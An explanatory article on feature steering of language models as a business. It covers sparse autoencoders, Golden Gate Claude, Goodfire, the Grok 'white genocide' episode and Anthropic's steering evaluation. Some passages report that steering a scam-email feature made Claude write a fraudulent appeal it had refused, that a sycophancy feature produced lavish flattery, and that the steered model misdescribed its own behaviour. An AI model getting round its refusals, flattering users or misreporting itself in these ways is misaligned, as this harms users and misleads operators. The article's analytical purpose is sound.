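# Feature steering as a commercial product: what companies offered, how it was received and what investors paid for

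## How feature steering works and what a buyer could want from it

Feature steering changes how a language model behaves while it runs. A language model is the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. It turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Some patterns in those numbers correspond to concepts a person would recognise, such as a famous bridge, a bug in computer code or flattery. Feature steering strengthens or weakens one of these patterns without retraining the model or changing the user's message.

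Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, publicly demonstrated the technique in May 2024 with Golden Gate Claude, a chatbot that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Startups then tried to sell steering to other companies. The most prominent, Goodfire, offered a steering interface and an API (a service that a customer's own software can call). It marked both as deprecated in February 2026, the same month it announced a valuation of $1.25 billion. Anthropic, which produced much of the evidence about steering, is also an investor in Goodfire.

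A business might want feature steering so that it can change a model's behavior for every user. A firm with a tutoring bot may want plainer language, for example, and a firm with a support desk may want less flattery. How dependable a control labeled "flattery" is depends on where the control comes from, but it sounds more dependable than a sentence asking the model not to flatter.

### Activations, neurons and features

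A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand of them, called the token's activation at that layer. The activations that matter most for steering are the values of a running total called the residual stream. Each layer takes this total as input, computes something from it and adds the result to the total for the next layer to use.

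A list of thousands of numbers also marks a point in space, just as latitude and longitude mark a point on the globe. *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts* (Lee, 2024) gives a well-known example. If you subtract the list for France from the list for Paris and add the list for Italy, you get the list for Rome. The step from France to Paris is a direction that means something like "capital of". A feature is a direction like this that tends to correspond to a single recognisable concept.

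Researchers first looked for concepts in individual neurons, the single numbers inside a layer that change with the input, with discouraging results. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* (2023) describes one neuron in a small model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Turning that neuron up would affect four unrelated things at once. The standard explanation is superposition. A model needs far more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a combination of many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts. Each combination is a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. Such a space has room for an enormous number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another, so the concepts interfere only a little.

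That account was challenged in late 2026, partly from inside Goodfire. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimated from a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main job. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that this defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. Other work tends to support Cammarata. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the learned features that had replaced them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output instead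 of what makes them fire, and found two unrelated contributions at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

The dispute affects what a steering company can sell. Goodfire built its product on the older view that nobody can access a model's concepts without first training a second network to separate them.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

The second network is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set, and it has two parts. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a strength for every feature i:

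f_i(x) = max(0, w_i · x + b_i)

Here w_i is a list of learned weights and b_i a learned offset. The dot means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. If the total comes out negative, the feature is off. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from those strengths:

x̂ = c + f_1(x) d_1 + f_2(x) d_2 + …

Each d_i is a feature's direction, and c is a constant. Training adjusts all the weights, offsets and directions to make one quantity as small as possible:

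loss = |x − x̂|² + λ (f_1(x) + f_2(x) + …)

The first term is the reconstruction loss, which grows as the copy departs from the original. The second is the sparsity penalty, a charge on every unit of feature strength, which makes it cheaper to explain an activation with a handful of features than with thousands. The number λ sets the trade between the two. (Written this way, the loss assumes directions of length 1. Otherwise the SAE could dodge the charge by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.)

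Researchers train an SAE without specifying the concepts it should find. They assume that if activations are sums of a few concept directions, the simplest description of them will consist of those concepts. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied this method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the Anthropic paper behind Golden Gate Claude. They trained three SAEs on activations from the model's middle layer, the largest with about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variation in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE never became active over ten million tokens, which leaves around 12 million that did. Templeton and colleagues thought even this set was incomplete, probably by orders of magnitude, and expected that finding every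 feature in every layer would take more computing power than training Claude.

A seller's catalogue of features is large but has gaps, and the text used for training affects which features it contains. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes how the company built its first public tool, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for layer 19 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Goodfire trained it on real chatbot conversations because SAEs trained on web text produced interesting features that carried over less well to chat. Its researchers suspected that many features governing the style of an answer sit on the special markers between speakers' turns, which web pages do not contain.

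### Putting names on the dials

Training an SAE produces numbered features without labels. To label them, Goodfire collected passages that activated each feature, some strongly and some weakly, and asked Claude what they had in common. Goodfire then tested each label by checking whether a model could use it to tell a passage that activated the feature from one that did not. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade from 0 to 3 how well passages matched a feature's proposed meaning. For four features they picked as straightforward, passages with strong activations matched well, and passages with weaker activations matched less well.

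Such labels describe what activates a feature, but the customer is paying for the effect of turning it up. Goodfire noticed that many of its most influential features were active on punctuation and special markers, so Claude labelled them as being about punctuation. Some features that looked alike also behaved differently, with one steering reliably and another doing little or nothing.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features in a Claude model that both appeared to represent "green", with similar example passages and associated words. When asked the colour of grass, the model changed its answer from green to red if the researchers suppressed the second feature, but suppressing the first had no such effect. The first turned out to concern green as a numerical colour code in programming. The researchers then assembled ten groups of similar-looking features and asked Claude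 Opus 4.7 to pick the one feature in each group that would steer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the passages that activated each feature. Information about which later features each candidate feeds into improved the score to 0.381. The groups were deliberately hard, but a customer choosing among several menu entries for "formal tone" has much the same problem.

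Other labelling methods work better. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) matched features to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, and kept only the features that scored well on a separate measure of their effect on the output. These steered far better than features with machine-written labels. But the method requires a collection of tagged text on the customer's subject, which an off-the-shelf catalogue was supposed to make unnecessary.

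### Adding and clamping

Once a feature has a direction d, there are two common ways to steer with it. The simpler one adds a fixed amount of the direction to the activation:

x′ = x + a d

The number a is the steering strength. The other method, clamping, holds the feature at a chosen strength a, whatever the text would have produced:

x′ = x + (a − f(x)) d

The second formula follows from how Anthropic carries out the operation. An SAE's copy of an activation is never exact, so the researchers split x into the copy and the leftover error. They change one feature's strength in the copy, then add the error back. The result is x plus a change along d, which preserves whatever the SAE failed to capture.

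Clamping and addition differ when the concept is already present. If a feature is at 1.4, clamping it to 1.5 does almost nothing, while adding 0.9 raises it to 2.3. Unlike addition, clamping to zero can switch a feature off where it is active without changing anything elsewhere. Anthropic mostly used clamping in its published experiments. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, found that addition worked better on average.

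A small example shows what happens to the rest of the activation. Suppose a model used only three numbers per token, and for some token x = (2, 1, 0). Let the flattery feature have the direction d = (0, 0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and a current strength f(x) = 0.6. Clamping it to 1.5 adds 0.9 of d:

x′ = (2, 1 + 0.54, 0 + 0.72) = (2, 1.54, 0.72)

The activation's length goes from about 2.2 to about 2.6. The 2 in first place stands for something else that the model was representing, perhaps the subject of the sentence, and it is still the largest number in the list. Now clamp the same feature to 10, which adds 9.4 of d:

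x′ = (2, 1 + 5.64, 0 + 7.52) = (2, 6.64, 7.52)

The length is now about 10.2. The 2 is still there, but flattery accounts for some 96% of the activation's squared length, up from 7%. Most current language models also rescale an activation to a standard size before a layer processes it. Rescaling the new list to its old length reduces the 2 to 0.44, compared with 1.7 under the gentler clamp. So under strong steering, later layers receive nearly the same input for every token, whatever the user wrote.

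Real models fail in this way. Templeton and colleagues found that clamping a feature to about 100 times its highest natural strength typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. Steering too weakly had no visible effect, and they usually had to go beyond the natural range to get an interesting one. They mostly worked between minus 10 and plus 10 times the maximum. At 3 times its maximum, a feature for errors in code made Claude report an error in a correct program. At minus 5 times, Claude read a faulty program and gave the output that a correct one would have produced. Goodfire was more cautious and limited users to the highest strength it had recorded, in either direction.

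The usable range of steering strengths also varies between models. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) measured average activation lengths of about 1,577 in an open Qwen model, 772 in an open Gemma model and 35 in an open Llama model, so a push of 10 that is substantial in the Llama model is negligible in the Qwen model. The range also varies between features, so Jørgensen and Hansen tuned each feature separately, using 20 test answers at each of 20 strengths, or 400 per feature. Goodfire found that SAEs often learn several near-copies of a feature, and that suppressing a behaviour frequently required lowering more than one of them, while strengthening it normally required only one feature.

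### Other ways to get the same behaviour

A customer who wants less flattery can also ask for it in the model's instructions, which is called prompting. Prompting works on any model, including closed ones whose owners don't release the weights (the numbers fixed in training), and trying a new version takes seconds. However, the instruction takes up room in every request, and the model may follow it unevenly. Jørgensen and Hansen remark that comparing steering with prompting can seem unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions. That is a fair point about research, but a buyer gets the benefit of that training free of charge and has no reason to discount it.

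Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on examples of the desired behaviour. LoRA, a cheaper version, trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the originals unchanged. Either way, someone has to collect examples, pay for the training run and check that nothing else got worse, and a new behaviour requires another run.

Steering does not require an SAE. A steering vector is any direction added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. People usually compute one by averaging the activations on text that shows the behaviour and subtracting the average on text that does not. Templeton and colleagues compared such vectors with feature steering in seven cases, using only one or two examples for each vector. Feature steering worked in all seven cases, and the vectors worked in two. But they had chosen cases where features were already known to work, and they wrote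 that the vectors might do as well or better with more examples.

The argument for features is that a direction made from a few of them should carry less unrelated information than a raw difference of averages. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) uses an SAE for this reason. It selects features by comparing texts that show the behaviour with neutral texts, so it still needs examples, as a difference of averages does.

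| Method | What the seller prepares | What it takes to run |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A written instruction | Any model, open or closed; extra text in each request |
| Fine-tuning | Example answers and a training run | Access to the weights or to the owner's training service; a changed model or add-on weights to serve |
| Steering vector from contrasting examples | Texts with and without the behaviour; a tested strength | Access to activations; serving software that can alter them |
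| Feature steering | An SAE for that model, labels and tested strengths | Access to activations; serving software that can alter them |

Steering adds almost no computation at run time, but it requires access to the model's activations, which only a company that runs the model has. Anthropic could therefore steer Claude, while Goodfire started with Llama, and a customer committed to a closed model has to wait for its owner to offer steering. Ordinary serving software also processes many customers' requests together, and a steering service has to apply a different change to each. When a better model comes out, the seller needs a new SAE and new feature labels for it.

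A steering service can also bypass a model's safeguards. Claude 3 Sonnet otherwise refused to write a fraudulent appeal for money, but it wrote one when a scam-email feature was set to 10 times its maximum activation. Goodfire removed many harmful features from its tool before release.

Training an SAE is expensive, but the seller does it only once per model and can spread the cost over many customers. It yields millions of features, and Templeton and colleagues could usually find a relevant one with a few well-chosen prompts. The features may also include concepts that nobody would have thought to collect examples for. This is probably the best commercial case for SAEs, but it is weaker if the model's own neurons work well enough. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) steered open models with plain neurons, which need no extra training,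 about as well as with trained methods.

### Four tests of a steering product

Whether any of the offerings was worth buying comes down to four questions.

1. **Does steering produce the behaviour the buyer wants?** A chatbot that talks constantly about a bridge proves that a feature has an effect. A business usually wants something less visible, such as a slightly warmer tone on every reply, and needs the label on the dial to be right.

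2. **What does it cost in quality?** Part of the cost is coherence, meaning how well the steered answer holds together as text and reasoning, which researchers usually have another model score. Another part is off-target effects, changes in behaviour that the feature's label does not predict. A customer can miss these for a long time, since few people think to check a tutoring bot's arithmetic after adjusting its tone.

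3. **Does it beat prompting and fine-tuning?** Steering can pass the first two tests and still be a poor purchase if a sentence in the instructions does the job as well. The comparison also has to give each method a fair amount of effort, because a carefully tuned feature will look good beside a careless prompt.

4. **Does anyone pay for it and keep using it?** Crowds will try a free demonstration for a day, and investors may put money into a steering company for its researchers or for products it has yet to build. The evidence that counts here is customers who run steering in their own products and are still paying for it after the novelty has gone.

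## Golden Gate Claude, the 24-hour public demonstration

On 21 May 2024 Anthropic published its paper on the features inside Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's medium-sized commercial model. Later that week Anthropic put a steered copy of the model on its website for anyone to try. The copy brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in answer to almost any question, and Anthropic took it down after 24 hours. A year later, when another company's chatbot kept bringing up one subject, several people compared it to Golden Gate Claude.

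### Finding the bridge

The bridge feature came from the largest of three SAEs. Templeton and colleagues had also trained smaller ones, with about 1 million and 4 million features, but even the smallest had far too many features to read through. They searched instead by giving Claude the phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge" and checking which features were most active on the last word. The most active was feature 31164353, which they took to represent the bridge itself. The next features represented the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square. Anyone choosing a feature to steer with has to pick from similar ones like these, and the researchers found this much easier once Claude had written labels for them.

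Nearly all of the feature's strongest activations were on mentions of the bridge, while weaker ones included similar bridges, monuments and other San Francisco sights. When the researchers fed in the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in languages including Japanese, Greek and Vietnamese, it was the most active feature on average in each language. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text.

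A world-famous bridge was an easy target, though. Whether an SAE has a feature for a concept depends heavily on how often the concept appears in the training text. Claude could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. They estimated that an SAE would need something like a billion working features to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, and their largest had about 12 million. A firm's product names, or the jargon of a small industry, are probably much closer to that level of rarity than the Golden Gate Bridge is. The model may still represent such things by combining more common features, but then no single feature controls them.

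Templeton and colleagues clamped the bridge feature to 10 times the highest strength they had recorded, at every token of every input. They suspected that steering required such a high value because a concept normally activates several related features together, and they were changing only one. Asked about its physical form, the unsteered Claude said that it was software and had no body. With the feature clamped, it said that it was the Golden Gate Bridge and praised its own orange colour and sweeping cables.

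### What Anthropic put online

Visitors to claude.ai could open the steered model by clicking a small picture of the bridge. Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, suggested some prompts to try. Asked how to spend $10, the model would recommend driving over the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it would write about a car that longed to cross the bridge in the fog. The announcement doesn't give the steering strength of the public version, so the factor of 10 is certain only for the example in the paper.

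Anthropic said the model was only a research demonstration and warned that it might behave in unexpected, "even jarring" ways. A notice in the chat told users not to expect "reasonable" responses.

In the announcement, Anthropic also described what it had done as "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. It said it had not used the more ordinary methods of asking the model to play a part, writing a system prompt (the text an operator places ahead of every conversation) or fine-tuning the model on extra examples.

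For anyone hoping to sell a product, steering seemed to avoid the drawbacks of both prompting and fine-tuning. If Anthropic had written "always mention the Golden Gate Bridge" in a system prompt, any customer could have copied it in a minute, and there would have been nothing new to sell. A fine-tuned model would have been harder to copy, but nobody could have said exactly what the training had changed. With steering, the operator changes one labelled quantity by a chosen amount and can set it back to normal at any time. Users can't see the change in the conversation or remove it by arguing with the model.

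In *golden gate claude, round 1*, a user who posts as riceissa (2024) asked the model why it was obsessed with the bridge and why it kept mentioning it. The model denied being obsessed and denied having mentioned the bridge. The user then proposed a game in which it had to avoid the bridge and San Francisco for ten answers. It agreed, but repeatedly lost, apologised and promised to be more careful. It got through one answer without naming either, by talking about low fog and sea winds in "the bay area". Eventually it gave up and said it might as well embrace the bridge.

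The transcript supports Anthropic's claim in one way, since the user couldn't undo the steering with an ordinary instruction. But for most businesses that would be a serious fault, because a customer who asks a support bot to stop mentioning an offer expects it to stop. The model also described its own behaviour incorrectly, so an operator could not have found the problem by asking it.

Anthropic's clamp was "surgical" in that it moved activations along a single direction, but it affected the model's responses on every subject a user raised.

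### A strange character

In *Golden Gate Claude*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) called the model "absurdly fun and weird". When he asked it to name a pet pelican, it first suggested Golden Gate, for the bird's orange colour and beautiful suspension cables. He also asked for a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels. The answer had a list of ingredients and seven numbered steps, but no pretzels. The ingredients included a box of Golden Gate Bridge bricks and a gallon of seawater, and one step required a hot air balloon or a helicopter. When the model went offline, Willison added a note that he would miss it.

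The press had already noticed the paper's bridge experiment. VentureBeat called it the most amusing of the experiments and compared steering to mind control. Its article also described how Anthropic's researchers had used steering to make Claude write a scam email and give exaggerated praise. In Pantsbuild's *Ladies and gentlemen, Golden Gate Claude*, a chat among software developers, one member singled out Anthropic's remark that it was beginning to understand how language models really work, and called it a terrifying sentence.

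People liked Golden Gate Claude's character, which was cheerful, apologetic and unable to stay off the subject of the bridge. It was funny because it failed at simple requests, but those failures would have made it useless to someone who wanted a pretzel recipe for a cookery site.

The parts a business could use were less visible. The steering stayed on for every message, and Anthropic showed that it could serve a steered version of a commercial model to the public, which a laboratory experiment wouldn't have shown. But everyone who clicked on the bridge got the same setting, so the demonstration didn't test whether Anthropic could serve a different setting to each customer.

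### When Grok got stuck

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, spent several hours bringing up the unfounded claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that it did so in reply to questions about a baseball player's salary and the renaming of HBO's streaming service.

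Tim Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, took this for "Golden Gate Claude style feature boosting in the wild". He was appalled at the politics but delighted to see the technique in use. He could think of no other reasonable explanation for such a complete obsession, and he estimated that xAI could have set it up in a day or two.

Two academics guessed at the cause in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech said it could have been a badly tested system prompt, a round of fine-tuning that had gone wrong, or something like Golden Gate Claude, which he said nobody does by accident. Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta thought xAI was just pasting text in front of users' questions. He argued that a subtler method would have taken longer and affected only the relevant questions. His second reason is weak, because Anthropic's clamp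 made Claude bring up the bridge even when asked about pelicans and pretzels.

By xAI's account, Guzdial was nevertheless right about the method. The company said someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI admitted that the change had bypassed its review process for prompts and promised further checks. It didn't name the person responsible. Nolan and Smith's *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’* (2025) reported that Grok's replies had already attributed its behaviour to an instruction from its creators. Platformer warned against trusting any chatbot on such a point, but xAI's statement also pointed to an instruction.

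Platformer, whose author discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, described Anthropic's method as more controlled than a prompt change, and much more work. The extra work is a difficulty for anyone selling steering, because a prompt edit can produce a similar result. Somebody at xAI had edited a prompt, and a well-informed admirer of steering couldn't tell the result from Golden Gate Claude.

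The answers differed somewhat, but not reliably enough to tell the two methods apart. Grok answered the question about HBO correctly before changing the subject, while Golden Gate Claude worked the bridge into the recipe itself. But Grok also took a treasure-hunt riddle to be about a South African protest song. A customer who sees only the answers would need another reason to pay for the more elaborate method.

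### From popularity to demand

Later that day, Kellogg added a more sober post to his thread, saying that he didn't see many good applications for this kind of steering outside misinformation campaigns and had never worked out how to use it to do tasks better.

The next day he was enthusiastic again. In a second *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025), he called Goodfire's platform "insane" and described it as "Golden Gate Claude as a service". He posted some of the steered model's answers. It described a breed of horse when asked about Bluesky, and when asked about Elon Musk it produced a life of Christ that ended in a loop of phrases about bread. With the steering request "unicorns and butterflies", it explained sparse autoencoders as small creatures in an enchanted forest, though it kept a little of the real explanation, including features and encoding.

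Kellogg is only one person, but he was unusually receptive. He knew how the technique worked, liked it, and had looked for a practical use. He still enjoyed it after failing to find one. His two threads, a day apart, are a good reason not to treat enthusiasm for Golden Gate Claude as a sign that people would buy steering.

The other evidence of popularity doesn't help much. Plushcap's *Golden Gate Claude* records 169 points for the announcement on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, which shows that they found it interesting. The announcement doesn't say how many people used the model, and one day's figures would not have shown whether they came back. Nobody paid for it or relied on it for work. The demonstration was also far easier to notice than the small adjustments that most businesses want.

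The paper's most commercially relevant example has a similar problem. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for sycophantic praise and clamped it to 5 times its maximum. When a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses", the model replied with a paragraph of praise that called the user an unmatched genius. Most companies would want to reduce flattery, and it is much harder to judge from one answer whether a model has become a little less flattering without becoming rude or less helpful.

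Anthropic hoped that the techniques used in the demonstration would make models safer, by adjusting features connected with dangerous code, crime or deception. It didn't present the demonstration as a product trial. Its Beta Steering API and its study of steering against social bias were separate efforts.

### Rebuilding it with the Eiffel Tower

Outsiders had no access to Claude's weights or Anthropic's SAE, so they couldn't measure how well Golden Gate Claude had worked. A researcher living in Paris later built a counterpart, the Eiffel Tower Llama. It used another of Meta's small open models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with SAEs that other researchers had published. The researcher found a suitable feature in layer 15 of the model's 32 on Neuronpedia, a free website for browsing and steering features.

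The first trials went badly because the steering strength that worked for one question failed for another. At a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by claiming to be a large metal structure, as intended, but at 11 it produced repetitive gibberish. When the researcher asked for ideas for starting a business, 8 had no obvious effect, and 11 produced a clear mention of the tower. A company can't readjust the strength for every message its customers send.

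The next step was to try a range of strengths on 50 prompts. Another model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it referred to the Eiffel Tower, whether it followed the user's instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, a kind of average that is zero if any grade is zero. The best results came from adding a push about half as long as a typical activation at that layer, and the range that worked was narrow. The tower didn't appear when the push was too weak, and when it was too strong the model stopped mentioning the tower and wrote strings such as "E E E E E".

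That best setting was about twice the feature's highest natural strength of 4.77. Anthropic had set its Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 times its maximum. In the Llama model, settings above 20, or roughly 4 times the maximum, almost always produced gibberish. Nobody outside Anthropic knows why Claude could be steered so much more strongly.

Claude's size may have helped, but part of the answer may be that steering strength is measured as a multiple of the feature's maximum. A typical activation in layer 15 of the Llama model has a length of about 15, so a push of 10 times the feature's maximum would be more than three times as long as the activation. If the bridge feature's maximum was small compared with Claude's activations, 10 times that maximum was a gentler push than it sounds. The paper gives the strength only as a multiple, so the question remains open.

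On a larger set of 400 prompts, the steered model averaged 1.03 for mentioning the Eiffel Tower, 1.35 for following instructions and 0.78 for fluency. Its combined score was 0.44, compared with 1.67 for an unsteered copy with a system prompt instruction to refer to the tower in every response.

The low combined score means that many answers failed completely. The harmonic mean of an answer's grades, each 0, 1 or 2, is either zero or at least 1. An average of 0.44 therefore means that at least 56% of the answers got a zero on at least one grade. Golden Gate Claude's users posted the answers they enjoyed, so their posts don't show how often a steered model fails in this way.

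The researcher then tried to improve the steering. Clamping the feature made the tower come up more often than adding to it did, without reducing fluency. *AxBench* had found that adding worked better with Google's Gemma models, so the better method may depend on the model or the concept. Clamping may have worked better here because other features in the model counteract the steering and affect a clamped feature less. The steered model sometimes said it was the Eiffel Tower, then corrected itself in the same answer. Making the model's choice of words less random and penalising repetition also improved fluency.

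Using more features helped much less. The published SAEs contained 19 features that clearly referred to the Eiffel Tower, spread over seven layers. The researcher picked eight from the middle layers and used an automatic search to find a good strength for each. Steering with two or all eight was only marginally better than steering with one. The answers became somewhat more fluent and followed instructions better, but they mentioned the tower slightly less. The extra features may have been near-copies of the first, or the search may have missed the best combination, since the grades varied widely from one answer to the next. Goodfire had also found that one feature was normally enough to strengthen a behaviour.

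Even with these improvements, steering performed worse than the system prompt. The test covered only one landmark in one small model, and a larger model might do better. The prompted model's one weakness was that its mention of the tower tended to be perfunctory.

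## Anthropic's Beta Steering API and its own test of steering

Less than a month after Golden Gate Claude, Alex Albert, Anthropic's head of developer relations, announced a Beta Steering API and invited developers to steer Claude themselves. Cerebral Valley's AI newsletter, *Week of June 17th*, listed the announcement among news its readers might have missed. In October 2024 Anthropic published a study in which its researchers steered 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet, with mixed results. The API never went on general sale.

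### The terms of the beta

Testers got access to a subset of Claude's features, along with documentation and example code. They would also get a Slack channel for talking to Anthropic's staff if enough people were interested. On the sign-up form, Anthropic warned that it couldn't admit everyone and would choose partly by what applicants planned to do. It asked testers to give feedback, post whatever they built and tag the company.

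Testers could not build a business on the API under these terms. They agreed not to use it in production systems or customer-facing apps, and Anthropic could change or discontinue the service at any time or revoke a tester's access for any reason. Testers also agreed not to use steering to cause harm or to get around Claude's ethical training. The Decoder's *Anthropic's "Beta Steering API" offers developers a sneak peek at the future* reported most of these conditions, so the offer's experimental status was public.

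Albert (2024) said in a late June conference talk, *What's new from Anthropic and what's next*, that "a few beta testers" could find features for particular attributes and clamp them, giving them a way to control Claude in addition to prompting. He hoped to offer the Steering API to more developers "in the very near future".

In the same talk, Albert presented Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released the week before. He described it as better than Claude 3 Opus, previously the company's best model, at a fifth of the price. The features Anthropic had published came from the older Claude 3 Sonnet. If the API used those features, as seems likely, anyone who wanted steering had to pass up the much better new model.

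There is no public record of anything built on the API, which isn't surprising given that there were so few testers and they had no permission to show the results to customers. But Anthropic had asked testers to share their work and told them their participation wasn't confidential, so a striking success would probably have become public.

### Twenty-nine features and five tests

Anthropic's own researchers produced the best evidence on whether steering was ready for customers. In *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Esin Durmus and colleagues asked whether steering reliably changed measured behaviour, whether it damaged the model's other abilities, and whether a feature's label predicted its effect.

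Durmus and colleagues (2024) took their features from the largest of the three SAEs behind the Golden Gate Bridge experiment. *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* lists all 29. Most concern age, gender, race, disability, political opinions or neutrality, and a few concern other topics, such as agreement, refusal and Asian food. The researchers steered by addition rather than clamping, at strengths from −20 to 20, a range they called arbitrary.

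Two of the five tests, MMLU and PubMedQA, measured capability. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, and PubMedQA has questions about medical research. A third, BBQ, measures nine kinds of social bias. A typical question describes two people from different groups and asks which of them did something, often without giving enough information to tell. The bias score rises when the model relies on a stereotype. The last two tests consisted of multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration.

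The researchers had the model answer each question ten times and recorded how often it chose each option. Ten answers give a rough estimate, and the scores fluctuated visibly even near a steering strength of zero, where steering should have very little effect. More samples would have required too much computing power, and reading the probabilities directly from the model would have taken a lot of engineering work.

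### Where capability held up

MMLU accuracy was highest at steering strengths between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The same range applied to all 29 features, which surprised the researchers. The pattern on PubMedQA was similar for most of the features.

A shared range would let a company selling steering set the same limits for every feature, but the company would still have to find out how strongly to steer each one. If the study measured strength in the same units as Templeton and colleagues, their clamp of 10 on the bridge feature was well outside the safe range.

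Even inside the range, "capability" did not cover everything a customer would care about. The researchers asked Claude to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". Unsteered, Claude offered six completions, five with "she" or "her" and one with "he". With a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" set to 5, it gave one completion, with "she", and added that nursing was historically a female profession but had many men in it. At 12, it said hello and talked about men in elementary teaching without completing the sentence.

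The answer at 12 is clearly broken. The answer at 5 is fluent and completes the task, but someone using a writing tool would wonder why it mentioned gender. A multiple-choice exam can't detect this kind of change.

### Less bias from one dial, more from another

The most encouraging result came from a feature labelled "multiple perspectives and balance". Setting it to 5 lowered the overall BBQ bias score by about 3%, while age bias fell by 17% and disability bias by 7% compared with the unsteered model. A second feature, "neutrality and impartiality", had a similar effect. Both tended to lower the scores in all nine categories, with the largest falls for age, disability and physical appearance. Only the neutrality feature reduced the model's accuracy on BBQ, and it did so slightly.

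A business might well buy a setting like this, because the label correctly suggested its effect, nobody had to collect training examples, and the capability tests showed little damage.

The "gender bias awareness" feature did worse. As its strength went from −5 to 5, the gender bias score rose by 10%, though most people would expect a feature with that label to lower it. Age bias rose slightly more, by 13%, although the feature isn't necessarily active on text about age.

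Anthropic suggested that the steered model might overemphasise gender, which the test would then count as bias. The feature's label was also based only on text where the feature is active, so a customer could learn from it that the feature was related to gender bias, but not whether to turn it up or down. Turning this feature down would presumably have reduced both kinds of bias, but nobody could know that without running the tests.

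Anthropic reported all these changes with percent signs, so it's unclear whether they are percentage points or relative changes. On the political questions it must have meant percentage points, because it described a drop from 25% to nearly zero as a decrease of 25%. It didn't specify the unit for the bias scores, but they are probably points too, because it plotted the category scores on a scale from 0% to 40%. If the age bias score started at 30%, a fall of 17 points would bring it to 13%, while a relative fall of 17% would only bring it to about 25%.

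The percentages also have different starting points. The falls of 17% and 7% compare the steered model with the unsteered one, while the rises of 10% and 13% cover the full range from −5 to 5. A customer who started with the unsteered model and increased the steering would see only part of those rises.

### The abortion feature that changed answers on immigration

Steering had its largest effects on the political questions. Between steering strengths of −5 and 5, a feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 points, and a feature for left-wing ideology lowered that share by 47 points. A "political neutrality" feature raised it from 32% to 50%, which Anthropic regarded as neutral.

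The anti-abortion feature raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, although it didn't appear to be active on text about immigration. The feature chosen for immigration, which is the one a customer would have picked from the list, changed them by only 3.9 points. This may be partly because its full description is about immigrants or foreigners taking jobs from native workers, which is narrower than immigration in general.

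The researchers concluded that there is no inherent reason for a feature's effects when steered to match the contexts that activate it. SAE training doesn't test how later layers use a feature after someone strengthens it.

They suspected that the model had linked the concepts internally. In American political writing, for example, people who oppose abortion often also want less immigration. A model trained to predict such text could use signs of one opinion to predict the other, and strengthening one would then affect both. The study didn't test this explanation, but its small experiment with prompts gives it some support.

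### The comparison with prompting

Durmus and colleagues wrote five prompts on each topic, ranging from strong support to strong opposition, and asked the same multiple-choice questions. In one prompt, they told Claude that it generally opposed abortion but might accept it in very limited circumstances. The table shows the lowest and highest results among the five prompts, and the change between −5 and 5 for the features.

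| What the researchers changed | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion prompts | 12.8% to 83.0% | 16.3% to 51.45% |
| Immigration prompts | 29.6% to 51.85% | 4.3% to 55.2% |
| Anti-abortion feature | Up 50 points | Up 21.6 points |
| Left-wing feature | Down 47 points | Down about 25 points |

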